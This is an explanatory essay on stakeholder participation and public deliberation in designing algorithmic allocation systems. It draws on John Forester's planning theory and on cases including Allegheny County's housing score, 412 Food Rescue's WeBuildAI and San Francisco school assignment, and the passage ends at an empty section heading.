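# Public deliberation in the design of algorithmic systems: John Forester's deliberative practitioner and stakeholder participation in machine learning

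## Why algorithms that share out public goods resemble planning problems

In public deliberation in the design of algorithmic systems, groups with different interests meet, learn about a problem together and work out options before anyone decides how a system will operate. An algorithmic system is a computer procedure, together with the rules and people around it, that helps make decisions about people. Many such systems are built with machine learning (ML), which fits a model to past data instead of requiring people to write every rule by hand. Public bodies use algorithmic systems to share out goods too scarce for everyone who qualifies, such as school places and subsidised housing.

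In *A Critical Pragmatism Approach for Algorithmic Fairness*, Gosciak, Levy and Koenecke (2026) apply the urban planning theorist John Forester's ideas about deliberation to the design of these systems. They argue that people who build algorithms now face a kind of problem that planners have struggled with for decades, in which the parties disagree about both what the problem is and how to solve it.

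### Value choices inside a housing score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has far fewer supported homes than homeless households. In 2019 it assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, but about 800 places opened up, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Since August 2020 the county has ranked applicants with a model that scores them from 1 to 10 using their public records. Staff still make the referral and can discuss a case when they think the score is wrong.

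A model cannot predict "need" directly, so someone has to choose events to represent it. A methodology report, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), lists four, all within twelve months: a stay in a psychiatric ward, four or more visits to an emergency room, a booking into jail, and a return to a shelter or to contact with street outreach workers. The county added the last of these, its measure of homelessness, only in its latest update, and gave it half the weight in the score. The other three events have a sixth each. The data do not determine these weights, which affect who gets housing. Men in the county's records had a 38 per cent risk of homelessness within a year, compared with 26 per cent for women, so the update shifted housing towards men. Women's share of the single people with the top score fell from 30 to 23 per cent. Among families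 in the range that usually gets housing, the share headed by women fell from 83 to 71 per cent. The department concluded that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources", but a women's shelter might well disagree.

The choice of events reflects a choice of principle. The county's score estimates how badly people would fare without a home, and so gives priority to those in greatest need. Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, contrasts this principle with giving the resource to those who will end up best off, as some selective schools do, and with giving it to those who will gain most from it, as battlefield medics do. A very sick applicant might rank first on need but low on expected gain.

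The choice of data also favours some applicants over others. People who have rarely used county services leave few records, so staff assess them with a questionnaire, and the higher of the two scores counts. In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) studied an earlier version of the tool and found that white clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to be assessed with the questionnaire, largely because the county had poorer data on white clients. The model had replaced an older survey that tended to score white clients higher, yet the racial gap in who received services did not shrink. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the questionnaire and partly to eligibility factors such as veteran status. It is also unclear exactly which inputs the model uses. The department states in its published answers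 that the model does not use race, but its methodology report of the same month includes race among the features it considered.

Deciding which errors matter most is also a choice. The department judges the model chiefly by precision, the share of high scorers who would come to harm if they got no housing. Of the people who scored 10, 58 per cent became homeless again within a year, against 32 per cent of all applicants. But they made up only 16 per cent of everyone who became homeless again, and a designer more worried about the people the tool misses would look at that figure first. The score needed to get housing is a choice too. In practice a single adult needs a 10 and a family needs a 7. Separate stocks of homes for families and single people help to explain the difference, but public bodies decided how large each stock should be.

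### Urban renewal and the planner as technician

American planners of the 1940s to 1960s made choices of this kind about whole districts, and many of them treated the work as a technical exercise. In what later writers called the rational-comprehensive model, the planner first stated the objectives, then drew up alternative plans, and then used systems analysis and computational models to measure each plan against the objectives. The planner's expertise gave them the authority to choose among the plans.

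Urban renewal applied the method on a large scale. Shortly after the Second World War, the federal government began paying cities to clear districts that officials classed as slums and to build on the land. Gosciak and colleagues recount that local governments eliminated entire neighbourhoods and forced out low-income residents of colour. The journalist Jane Jacobs, the programme's best-known opponent, pointed to places that had declined after redevelopment, such as Morningside Heights in New York, where the city had replaced a slum with a middle-income housing project. Jacobs thought that planners such as Robert Moses, who pushed through much of New York's large-scale construction, worked from an abstract idea of a good city and ignored how people used the existing one.

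The damaging decision came before any calculation, when an official looked at a poor but functioning neighbourhood and wrote down "slum" as the problem and clearance as the objective. Better arithmetic would not have helped, because every alternative plan then addressed the wrong problem, or at least one that the residents would not have raised.

### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the Berkeley professors Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that science and engineering mostly deal with "tame" problems, which have a clear statement and a recognisable solution, while planners deal with what they called "wicked" problems. They listed ten marks of a wicked problem. Gosciak and colleagues apply all ten to mortgage lending in the United States, where lenders use algorithms to score applicants and racial gaps in approval persist. The argument depends mainly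 on four of the ten.

A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. One party calls a lending algorithm fair if two applicants who differ only in race get the same prediction. Another asks for a correction because the prediction relies on incomes and credit histories that past discrimination shaped. The two parties are describing different problems, so they are not yet comparing solutions.

The problem also has no stopping rule, so work on it ends when people run out of money or patience. Suppose engineers clean the data until the lender's predictions show no bias on any test they know. The racial gap in home ownership would remain, and the lender could still vary its risk thresholds or help with down payments.

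Solutions to a wicked problem are good or bad, not true or false, but some questions in a fairness dispute do have true answers. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used records to determine whether the old Allegheny survey scored white clients higher. But more records could not settle whether homelessness should count for half the score and jail for a sixth.

Finally, every attempt is a "one-shot operation", because it leaves traces that nobody can undo. This is true of software too, even though code is easy to change. Allegheny County has already revised its model twice, but a revision does nothing for a household that spent the previous winter in a shelter under the old weights. Similarly, a family that a lender wrongly refused may have lost years of rising property value.

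### Why fairness formulas cannot end the dispute

Computer scientists have tried to make fairness precise by defining it as an equality between groups. Take a tool that flags people as likely to come to harm. Fairness could mean that a flag is equally reliable in each group, so that the same share of flagged people really would come to harm. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). It could also mean that people who would have been safe run the same risk of a wrong flag (the false-positive rate, FPR), or that the tool misses the same share of those who would come to harm (the false-negative rate, FNR). Alexandra Chouldechova, later a co-author of the Allegheny study, showed in 2017 that one identity ties these quantities to the base rate *p*, the share of a group that comes to harm:

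FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates and a tool's flags are equally reliable in both, its false-positive and false-negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups unless the tool is perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. Suppose each group has 100 people, the tool catches 60 per cent of those who would come to harm, and three in four of its flags are right. In the first group it flags 40 people and is wrong about 10 of the 50 who would have been safe, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. In the second it flags 24 and is wrong about 6 of the 70 who would have been safe, a rate of under 9 per cent. The same constraint applies to men and women in Allegheny, whose risks of homelessness differ.

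The conflict is milder in practice than the algebra suggests. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers who tolerated small disparities found many models that nearly satisfied the conflicting measures at once. Somebody must still decide how large a disparity is acceptable and which group will bear it.

Fairness measures can also rank the same groups differently. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, compared two ways of judging how a regional homelessness system had assigned its services. "Improvement" is how much better a household does than it would have with the least useful service for that household, and "regret" is how far it falls short of what the most useful one would have achieved. Suppose that the best service could raise families' chances of leaving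 homelessness by 40 points and single adults' by 10, and that the system delivers gains of 20 and 8. Families do better on improvement, by 20 points to 8, but single adults do better on regret, because they fall only 2 points short while families fall 20 short. Mashiat and colleagues proved that both measures can be equal across groups only if the groups have the same amount to gain on average. In the real records, the two measures led to opposite conclusions about whether the system favoured households with children or those without.

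Results like these rule out some combinations of demands, which saves the parties from pursuing them, but they give no reason to keep one demand over another. That choice depends on what a mistake does to a person. A false positive in a detention decision locks up someone who would not have offended, whereas a false negative on a housing list leaves someone on the street. The formulas also treat the number of homes as fixed, though many applicants would want to discuss that number first.

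### Arnstein's ladder

If experts cannot settle such questions alone, the affected public has a claim to take part, and American cities had already tried involving residents by the late 1960s. Sherry Arnstein had advised the federal housing department on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked the cities' practices on eight rungs by how much power residents had over the result. She wrote that without a redistribution of power, participation is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

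The two lowest rungs do not count as participation. In *manipulation*, officials put people on committees to win their support. City housing officials filled urban renewal advisory committees with the local elite, and the subcommittees that were supposed to protect minority residents mostly just lent their names to what people had come to call "Negro removal" plans. In *therapy*, officials set out to cure the participants. When a Pennsylvania father complained that a hospital doctor had sent his dying baby home, the local anti-poverty agency invited him to child-care classes.

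Arnstein called the next three rungs tokenism. *Informing* is one-way communication from officials to residents. In Providence, an official gave a long technical explanation of why a neighbourhood that was half black and half white should get four playgrounds in the white part and two in the black part, and the residents' representatives gave in. *Consultation* invites opinions through surveys, neighbourhood meetings and hearings, with no assurance that anyone will act on them. Organisers in New Haven asked a largely hostile crowd to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, and called that participation. *Placation* gives a few hand-picked residents seats on a board where those already in power can outvote them.

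On the top three rungs, residents hold real power. *Partnership* means they negotiate with officials under rules neither side can change alone. Philadelphia residents won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, a budget of more than $20,000 a month and the right to hold up any plan until the city had settled its differences with them. Under *delegated power* they have the dominant say, as in New Haven's Hill neighbourhood, whose residents later gained eleven of twenty-one seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. With *citizen control* they run a programme outright. No Model City reached that rung, because city councils kept final approval. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities had come to share power significantly, and in all but one of those, angry residents forced the change.

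Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and a real city might need 150 rungs. The ladder also measures only who decides.

### Consultation, participation and deliberation

Participation, the widest of the three terms, covers every way affected people help shape a decision. In consultation, an organiser asks for their views but makes the decision itself. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services consulted people through focus groups with homeless clients and meetings with service providers and funders. Some participants feared that the model would misjudge people with thin records, and the department addressed this concern with its questionnaire. The consultation therefore had an effect, but the department chose the events and the weights, and applicants cannot opt out of the score.

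Deliberation is an exchange in which participants with different interests give reasons, learn from one another and may change their views before anyone decides. Arnstein's examples show why this matters. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds, but most of them had answered without knowing what other options they had. Arnstein suspected that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. Arnstein classifies the Denver case as consultation, which is right about who held the power, but the exchange itself was closer to deliberation. Conversely, a residents'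 board can have full control and vote without discussing anything.

Gosciak and colleagues observe that most participatory projects in machine learning consult people through interviews or group discussions, and that open deliberative meetings remain rare. Those who want the public involved disagree about what participation is for. Some want designers to collect people's preferences and opinions and use them to build a better system. Gosciak and colleagues, following Forester, want divided groups to deliberate in public over what the problem is and what the options are before the design is fixed. Others, closer to Arnstein, argue that power must shift first, because people who cannot block or change a system gain little from being asked about it or from discussing it.

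## Collecting preferences and consulting stakeholders

People who agree on a principle often disagree about the number an algorithm needs to apply it. Everyone at a public meeting on housing might accept that the neediest should come first and still differ on whether homelessness should count for half the score or a third. If the meeting ends with a statement of principle, an engineer has to pick the number afterwards, usually alone. The best argument for asking people structured questions is that it avoids this problem, because a program can convert the answers into weights without anyone interpreting them. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a system on this reasoning in *WeBuildAI*.

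In preference elicitation, organisers ask people to rank or compare options and combine their answers by a formula. Adding a participant costs almost nothing, and organisers can reach thousands of people who would never attend a meeting. Every answer also counts according to a known rule, whereas confident speakers can crowd out others in a meeting. Designers who skip this step may overlook constraints that matter to the people affected, as happened when developers in Boston wrote software to set school start times in a way that would reduce racial disparities. After local opposition, the city did not adopt the software.

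Even critics of preference elicitation report successes. *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, 2023) describes a kidney-exchange study in which researchers asked people which patients should have priority and adjusted the matching algorithm accordingly. In experiments, patients who are usually hard to match did better.

### From comparisons to a vote

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, passes on surplus food. A shop or canteen offers a donation, a staff dispatcher picks a food pantry or shelter to receive it, and a volunteer drives it over. One dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day and tended to choose recipients that came easily to mind, so a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted a program to suggest recipients, but its staff did not know how to weigh need against distance.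 Donors are often in wealthier areas, so taking food to the people who need it most can mean longer drives.

Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants over a year: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donors. Earlier interviews had produced eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the last donation. In a session, each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients that differed on these factors and chose which one in each pair should get the food.

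From these choices a program estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor. It treated the value of a recipient *x* to person *i* as a weighted sum:

*u*ᵢ(*x*) = *β*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *β*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ᵢ₈*x*₈

Here the *x*'s are the recipient's factors on a scale from 0 to 1, and the *β*'s are the person's weights. People are not perfectly consistent, so the method models their judgement of a recipient as varying randomly around this value and estimates the weights that best fit their choices. Suppose a volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time, 3 for poverty and 0 for everything else. A nearby pantry in a comfortable area, with 0.2 for travel time and 0.3 for poverty, scores 0.5. A more distant one in a poor area, with 0.5 for travel time and 0.8 for poverty, scores 1.4 and ranks higher.

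Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. The 15 who stayed to the end compared their rule with the learned model, and ten said the learned model represented them better. On 50 new pairs, the learned models predicted participants' answers correctly 83 per cent of the time on average, compared with 78 per cent for the handwritten rules. For one volunteer, the learned model was right only 56 per cent of the time, slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

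When a donation arrives, the program uses each person's model to rank all the organisations that could take it. It then combines the rankings by the Borda count, in which an option earns more points the higher a voter places it. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Suppose three voters rank pantries A, B and C:

| Voter | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
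|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 5 | 1 |

B wins if every voter counts equally, but all except one of the participants thought that voters should not. On average they proposed giving staff 46 per cent of the vote, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The study included only three staff, so each had about 15 per cent of the vote, compared with 3 per cent for each person from a recipient organisation. Weights like these can change the outcome. If voter 1 in the table were a member of staff whose ranking counted five times, A would beat B by 11 points to 9.

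The program shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations, and the dispatcher chooses among them. Nearly all the participants wanted a person to keep that role. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know which place loves peaches because it bakes pies. Commercial tools divide the work similarly. According to Food Rescue Hero's *People Over Algorithms*, its software suggests recipients using several factors, including the time since they last received a donation, and leaves decisions that depend on relationships to people.

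Lee and colleagues tested the program on 1,760 past donations. On the Gini index, where 0 means every organisation gets the same amount and 100 means one gets everything, the dispatchers' decisions scored 68 and the program's 42. The half of the organisations that received least would have had about 20 per cent of the donations instead of 5. The program would also have sent food to poorer areas and cut the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. It could improve on both need and distance because the dispatchers had been choosing out of habit and convenience.

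These are good results for the program, but they provide little evidence about the effect of participation. The test compared the program with the dispatchers and with random choice, which spread the food even more evenly. It did not include a formula that engineers or staff had written on their own, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the participants' views. The test was also a simulation, and a field trial was still to come.

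The effects on the participants are more closely tied to the method. Many of them came to trust the charity more. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave just as much weight to need. One staff member concluded that she had probably been hearing only from people who complained. One volunteer, however, lost some trust in the charity after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. They all learned this from seeing one another's models, a step that the method does not require and that the researchers had added to get feedback.

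### What a vote among models leaves out

The people who ate the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues reasoned that these clients knew little about how the food reached them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. Wider recruitment could fix this, but other limits are inherent in the method.

How researchers ask about preferences can change the answer. One dispatcher's handwritten rule favoured low-income areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients she favoured short drives, because the pairs reminded her of a working day. She kept the model built from her comparisons because it was more practical, though her own rule appealed to her as a way of pushing herself. The program needed a single set of weights, but it is hard to say which was her real preference, since the rule seems to have reflected an ideal and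 the comparisons a habit.

Voters also cannot rank an option that nobody has listed. Suppose the donation in the table is frozen meat, and pantry C keeps coming last because it has no freezer. All three voters might prefer buying C a freezer to any of the listed outcomes. The count would not show this however many people voted, but someone from C could easily suggest it in a conversation. Rankings don't show how much is at stake either. A pantry that will have to turn people away on Friday gets the same 2 points from its supporter as one that would merely find the food useful.

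Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result without changing any votes. Suppose three of five voters prefer A to B and the other two prefer B to A. With only these two options, A wins by 3 points to 2. If C is added, and the three voters rank the options A, B, C while the two rank them B, C, A, then A has 6 points, B has 7 and C has 2. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. At 412 Food Rescue the list came from a database of eligible organisations, which left little freedom to choose the options. A city has far more freedom when it selects three or four plans to put to its residents.

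Supporters of elicitation can fairly reply that deliberation also has to end with a list and a decision, but deliberation lets participants change the list first. Lee and colleagues acknowledged this limit of elicitation and suggested that polarised groups might need public deliberation in an open forum as well as a vote.

### School places in San Francisco

Food rescue was an easy test because the participants largely agreed on what they wanted and none stood to lose much, whereas parents competing for school places have conflicting interests and more to lose.

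In 2011 San Francisco's school district began to assign children with a matching algorithm. Families could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked. Each school gave priority to certain children, such as the younger siblings of its pupils and children who lived near schools with poor test results, and a lottery broke ties. The program then looked for trades. If Ana has top priority at School A but prefers School B, and Ben has top priority at School B but prefers School A, they swap and their assignments are final. The program then repeated the search among the remaining children. The algorithm doesn't use machine learning, but districts have assigned school places by stated preference for decades, so there is a long record of the practice.

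San Francisco wanted its school assignment system to provide fair access and integrated classrooms. Instead, segregation grew and families found the system hard to use, and in 2018 the Board of Education voted to redesign it. For *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) interviewed parents, read the district's policy documents and traced the failure to three assumptions about preferences.

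Parents put their lists of schools together from school tours, disorganised websites and friends' advice, but the system assumed that families already had fixed preferences and only needed to report them. White, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers all wanted the same few schools, which often had more white, well-off pupils. After all the work of making a list, many parents defended it as simply the best thing for their child, which made compromise harder.

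It also assumed that a list captures everything relevant about a family's needs. A family without a car may leave a good school off its list because no school bus goes there. The district might then assume that the family had never heard of the school and send a brochure, when the family needs a bus. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted strong programmes in poorly funded neighbourhoods, with protected access for local children, which parents cannot ask for by ranking existing schools.

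Finally, the system relied on the assumption that satisfying individual families would produce a good result for the city. But families' choices were segregated, so the schools would have remained segregated even if every child had got their first choice. The district gave priority to children from areas with the weakest schools, and most of them got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools. A district that judged its system by the share of children who got their first choice would have thought it was doing well.

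In a 2023 study, Robertson and colleagues drew on 27 interviews in San Francisco and neighbouring Oakland to turn these criticisms into questions for any "preference language", the form in which a system lets people state what they want. They ask how much of people's needs the form can express, how much effort it takes to fill in, and whether adding up the answers can serve a goal the group shares. The effort can be considerable. A single mother in Oakland took a week-long class to learn how to apply and what to look for in a school. Until recently, parents in San Francisco had to hand in their lists at the district's office.

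These demands conflict. A form that lets people express more usually takes longer to complete, which is hardest on parents with little time. Robertson and colleagues suggest offering each family a shorter list of schools, paying for one-to-one help, and raising the priority of the groups most underrepresented at a school until the mix improves. Their San Francisco interviews included few disadvantaged families, so the better evidence on effort comes from Oakland, where they sought such families out. They also accept that elicitation works well when participants know the subject and have roughly equal power, conditions that the food charity meets far better than the schools do.

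### Asking people about the goal itself

One reply from the elicitation side is to ask people more. In most systems for sharing things out, the designer sets the goal, such as the greatest total benefit, and people report only what they want for themselves. In 2024 Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, proposed asking them about the goal too. In their main example, people also report how much they dislike inequality, and the value that person *i* places on an outcome becomes

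*v*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *α*ᵢ × (how far *i* is behind others) − *β*ᵢ × (how far *i* is ahead of others)

where *u*ᵢ is the person's own benefit, *α*ᵢ is how much they mind being worse off than others and *β*ᵢ is how much they mind being better off. To measure how far someone is behind, the formula adds up the gaps to everyone who has more and divides by the number of other people. It measures how far they are ahead in the same way.

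Suppose a program can give Ana 10 units of benefit and Ben 2, or give Ana 6 and Ben 5. Under the usual goal, the program picks the first division because its total benefit is 12 rather than 11. Now suppose Ana and Ben both choose an *α* of 0.4 and a *β* of 0.2. Under the first division, Ana's value is 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 8.4 and Ben's is 2 − 0.4 × 8 = −1.2, for a total of 7.2. Under the second, Ana's value is 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 and Ben's is 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 4.6, for a total of 10.4, so the program picks the more equal division.

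Shirali and colleagues proved that the share of total benefit lost in this way rises at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality and does not grow with the number of people. However, any one person's largest possible loss can grow with the size of the group.

This answers part of the criticism. Several of the parents whom Robertson and colleagues interviewed supported integration, and a form like this would have let them say so. But the result is theoretical, and it depends on people honestly reporting how much inequality they would accept. Someone still has to write the list of goals, too. The Advisory Council in San Francisco was asking for better schools in certain neighbourhoods, which is different from dividing the existing places more fairly.

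### Consulting families on the redesign

Stakeholders can make such requests during consultation because open questions allow any answer. San Francisco's long redesign shows what can happen to those answers afterwards.

Researchers had been helping the district plan a replacement since 2019. In 2020 the Board approved a system in which families would choose among the schools in a zone. The economist Alvin Roth, who followed the story on a blog about market design, quotes the researchers' conclusion that no policy they examined was better than the others in every respect (Roth, 2026, *School choice in San Francisco*). In simulations, the researchers found that zones would keep children closer to home but reduce choice, while a citywide system could reduce segregation further but would make it harder for families to predict their child's school.

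In autumn 2026, while its lottery was still running, the San Francisco Unified School District invited families to fill in an online survey about a new way of assigning children to elementary schools. According to the district's form, *School Reorganization* (2026), staff would review the answers every week and summarise them for the district's leaders and the Board, which had two options to consider. Shortly before the Board met, Maxwell (2026) reported in *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* that families were asking the district to slow down because they thought neither option dealt with inequities in underserved neighbourhoods.

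On 13 October the Board voted 5 to 2 to develop a neighbourhood-based system, which is due to start in 2028. Maxwell (2026) reports in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* that parents had given more support to the alternative, which kept more choice. Staff now have to draw the boundaries. The district has also promised to invest in all its schools, but Boehm (2026), in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, found that many families doubted the plan would work and expected to dislike it even more than the lottery.

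The Board may have been right to choose the less popular plan. Parents who make their views known are not a fair sample of the city, and the lottery had failed many of the children it was supposed to help. However, assigning children by address has its own well-known fault, because segregated neighbourhoods produce segregated schools. The promised investment is the part of the plan closest to what the Advisory Council had been asking for since 2017, and it may matter more than the assignment rule. A survey can count the families who worry about each of these things, but it doesn't let them work out together what to do.

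### How designers of AI systems consult people

Designers of AI systems also mostly consult stakeholders. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers on designing AI systems with participatory methods. They asked why each project's designers wanted participation, what was open to discussion, who took part and in what form. They placed each answer on a scale from consulting people, through including them and collaborating with them, to letting them own the project. Most answers fell at the consulting end, and consultation is a form of tokenism on Arnstein's ladder.

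| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let stakeholders shape the user interface | 80 |
| Left the choice of participants to the project's leaders | 74 |
| Collected preferences or values, for example by survey or interview | 68 |
| Met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Let stakeholders shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let stakeholders influence the model, such as its features or thresholds | 8 |
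| Involved community members from start to finish | 3 |
| Let stakeholders decide against using AI | 0 |

The zero in the last row partly reflects how the researchers chose their papers. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. The two eights are more informative. Nine projects in ten did not consult participants on choices like the weights and cut-off scores in Allegheny County's housing tool, and asked them instead about matters such as how the system should explain its results on screen.

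Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects, and few of them were content with this. Those in companies had to justify participation with performance targets set by senior management. Academics needed to publish quickly and could not count on funding for long relationships with a community. A researcher on a public-sector project noted that the children it affected had no say, because the law does not let them make such decisions. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" sometimes meant two hours of people's time, and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues are less sure, because a token exercise, which critics call participation-washing, can replace a better one.

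Many teams saved time by using substitutes for the people affected. One team designing a health-counselling chatbot hired actors to play patients. An interviewee from industry asked colleagues to speak for the demographic groups they belonged to, but conceded that people who work for a technology company are unusual in other ways. Some teams left all contact with participants to specialists in user research, and one team member "hardly got to talk to them at all".

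Delgado and colleagues count models of people's preferences, like those at 412 Food Rescue, among these substitutes. Such a model records what someone thought on the day they trained it. One interviewee, who had built such a system for allocating resources, found that many participants' priorities changed greatly during the process. People who had first thought only of their own area began to wonder, after a series of comparisons, whether they should care about poverty elsewhere. The interviewee compared modelling their values to "trying to hit a moving target". These changes are a nuisance for an engineer who needs stable weights, but they are encouraging for anyone who favours deliberation, because people had begun to reconsider their views after only comparing pairs of options on a screen.

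The 80 papers all date from 2023 or earlier, and AI has changed a great deal since then. But what Gosciak and colleagues observed in 2026 suggests that the habit of consulting stakeholders has lasted.

### Turning talk into data

Even teams that want to go further run into a technical obstacle. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 "participation brokers", their name for people who bring participants into a machine learning project and turn the participants' contributions into something the project can use. The researchers sought out projects with a reputation for collaboration, so a lack of goodwill is unlikely to explain the problems the brokers described.

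Classification models usually learn from examples that people have labelled. Suppose a team is building a filter for abusive messages and asks members of a community to mark each message as abusive or not. One person says that a certain word is an insult from a stranger but a joke between friends. Another says that the real problem is that nobody answers complaints. The team could account for the first point by adding a column that shows who sent the message, but the data has no place for the second, which may be more important.

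The brokers had seen participants arrive wanting to talk about their problems and become frustrated when the conversation narrowed to data formats. As one broker put it, "sometimes the community just doesn't want to engage that way". Some brokers ran tutorials so that participants would understand what the model needed. The tutorials improved the data but left participants to do most of the adapting.

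Most of the brokers found it hardest to involve people while engineers were building the model, and several preferred to bring participants in afterwards to judge the result. In some projects in poorer countries this gave participants real influence, because local experts tested the model and decided whether it was good enough to use. But by then the purpose of the model was already settled. Many brokers opened their projects with a demonstration, since few people could picture what a model might do for them. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that starting this way makes it harder for the group to conclude that it does not need a model.

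People affected by a system they don't use were the hardest to include. Brokers usually gave priority to the intended users, such as the doctors who would work with a diagnostic tool. "We're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development," one broker said. Other brokers had trouble finding anyone who cared enough to come, or doubted whether people who only receive a system's decisions needed to be there.

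Cooper and Zafiroglu want brokers to become educators and advocates who treat participants' frustration and dissent as useful feedback. This would be hard for brokers, who often work for the team building the system. Participants would also still be talking to the designers through a go-between, even though many of their disagreements are with one another.

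## Forester's account of the deliberative practitioner

John Forester's deliberative practitioner brings together people whose main quarrel is with one another and helps them learn and decide. A go-between who turns people's views into data, like the brokers whom Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed, can do little for such participants. Forester began as an engineering student and went on to teach city planning at Cornell University. According to *Planning for Possibilities Through Critical Pragmatism* (Forester, Pappalardo and Westin, 2026), he was a teaching assistant to Rittel and Webber shortly after they published their essay on wicked problems. He later spent 18 months observing a city planning department because he wanted to base his theory on what planners did at work.

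### Schön's reflective practitioner

Forester built on *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) by Donald Schön, a planning scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Schön argued, against the conventional view, that professionals often can't solve a problem by applying the theory they learned in training, because it doesn't fit the case in front of them. Instead, they experiment. They frame the problem in one way, act on that framing and look at what happens. If the results, which Schön called "backtalk", are surprising, they frame the problem differently and try again. Gosciak and colleagues explain that, over the years, a practitioner builds up a "repertoire" of cases to draw on when a new one looks similar.

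Suppose an analyst working on a housing score like Allegheny County's notices that people with few public records score low. The analyst frames this as a missing-data problem and adds a questionnaire. The new scores turn out to favour white applicants, so the analyst reconsiders the framing and asks which hardships the questionnaire picks up and which it misses. The analyst takes this step because of what the failed first attempt revealed, not because a textbook rule prescribes it.

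Forester admired this account enough to spend his first sabbatical at MIT in the mid-1980s, largely to work with Schön. He sat in on an introductory course, and when Schön took the class through a World Bank consultation, Forester thought Schön was doing far more than the theory described. The theory explained how a professional learns from results, but it left out how a group forms, how taking part changes people's sense of themselves, and how the work connects to political agendas. Forester came to think the popular appeal to reflection was "often right, but not quite right enough".

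This is a fair criticism of the 1983 book, though less so of Schön's work as a whole. Giusy Pappalardo, one of Forester's co-authors, points out that Schön also wrote with Chris Argyris about how organisations learn, including how their members come to question shared assumptions. Pappalardo expects Forester would still find that work too centred on individuals and not political enough.

### Learning with the other parties

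The analyst in the housing example reframed the problem alone. A shelter manager might have known from the start that applicants hide a drug habit from a stranger with a form, and an applicant might have said that the form was a minor problem compared with the two-year wait. Neither is likely to say this calmly. In *The Deliberative Practitioner* (1999), Forester deals with settings where participation brings suspicion of government, anger between the parties and power plays as well as reasoned argument.

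In that book Forester distinguishes practitioners who learn as they act *on* a situation from those who learn "as they act with others". The difference matters because other people frame the problem in their own ways and can refuse to cooperate. An architect can redraw a staircase as often as necessary, but residents whom a planner has misjudged may not come to the second meeting. Forester and two fellow editors later combined the two ideas, arguing that planners will fail to reframe the problem if they neglect reflection and will lose the cooperation they depend on if they neglect deliberation.

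Emotion matters in Forester's account because it can carry information. He drew on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that novels can teach ethics by showing particular people facing particular choices, and that feeling and intellect both help us understand such choices. If a resident shouts at a meeting about a new shelter, the cause may be a promise the city broke ten years earlier. A chair who restores order and returns to the agenda will not learn this, and will probably misread every later objection from the same street.

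Forester also expects deliberation to change the people who take part. In a 2000 review that Forester and colleagues reprint in part, the planning scholar Heather Campbell describes the aim as getting beyond bargaining over interests, so that people see how much they depend on one another and arrive at new understandings and values. The practitioner is an "activist mediator" who neither decides for the group nor accepts whatever it agrees on. Forester differs most from those who collect preferences in hoping that people's priorities will change. This is ambitious, since a group can produce a good plan without anyone's values changing.

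### What Forester takes from Dewey and Habermas

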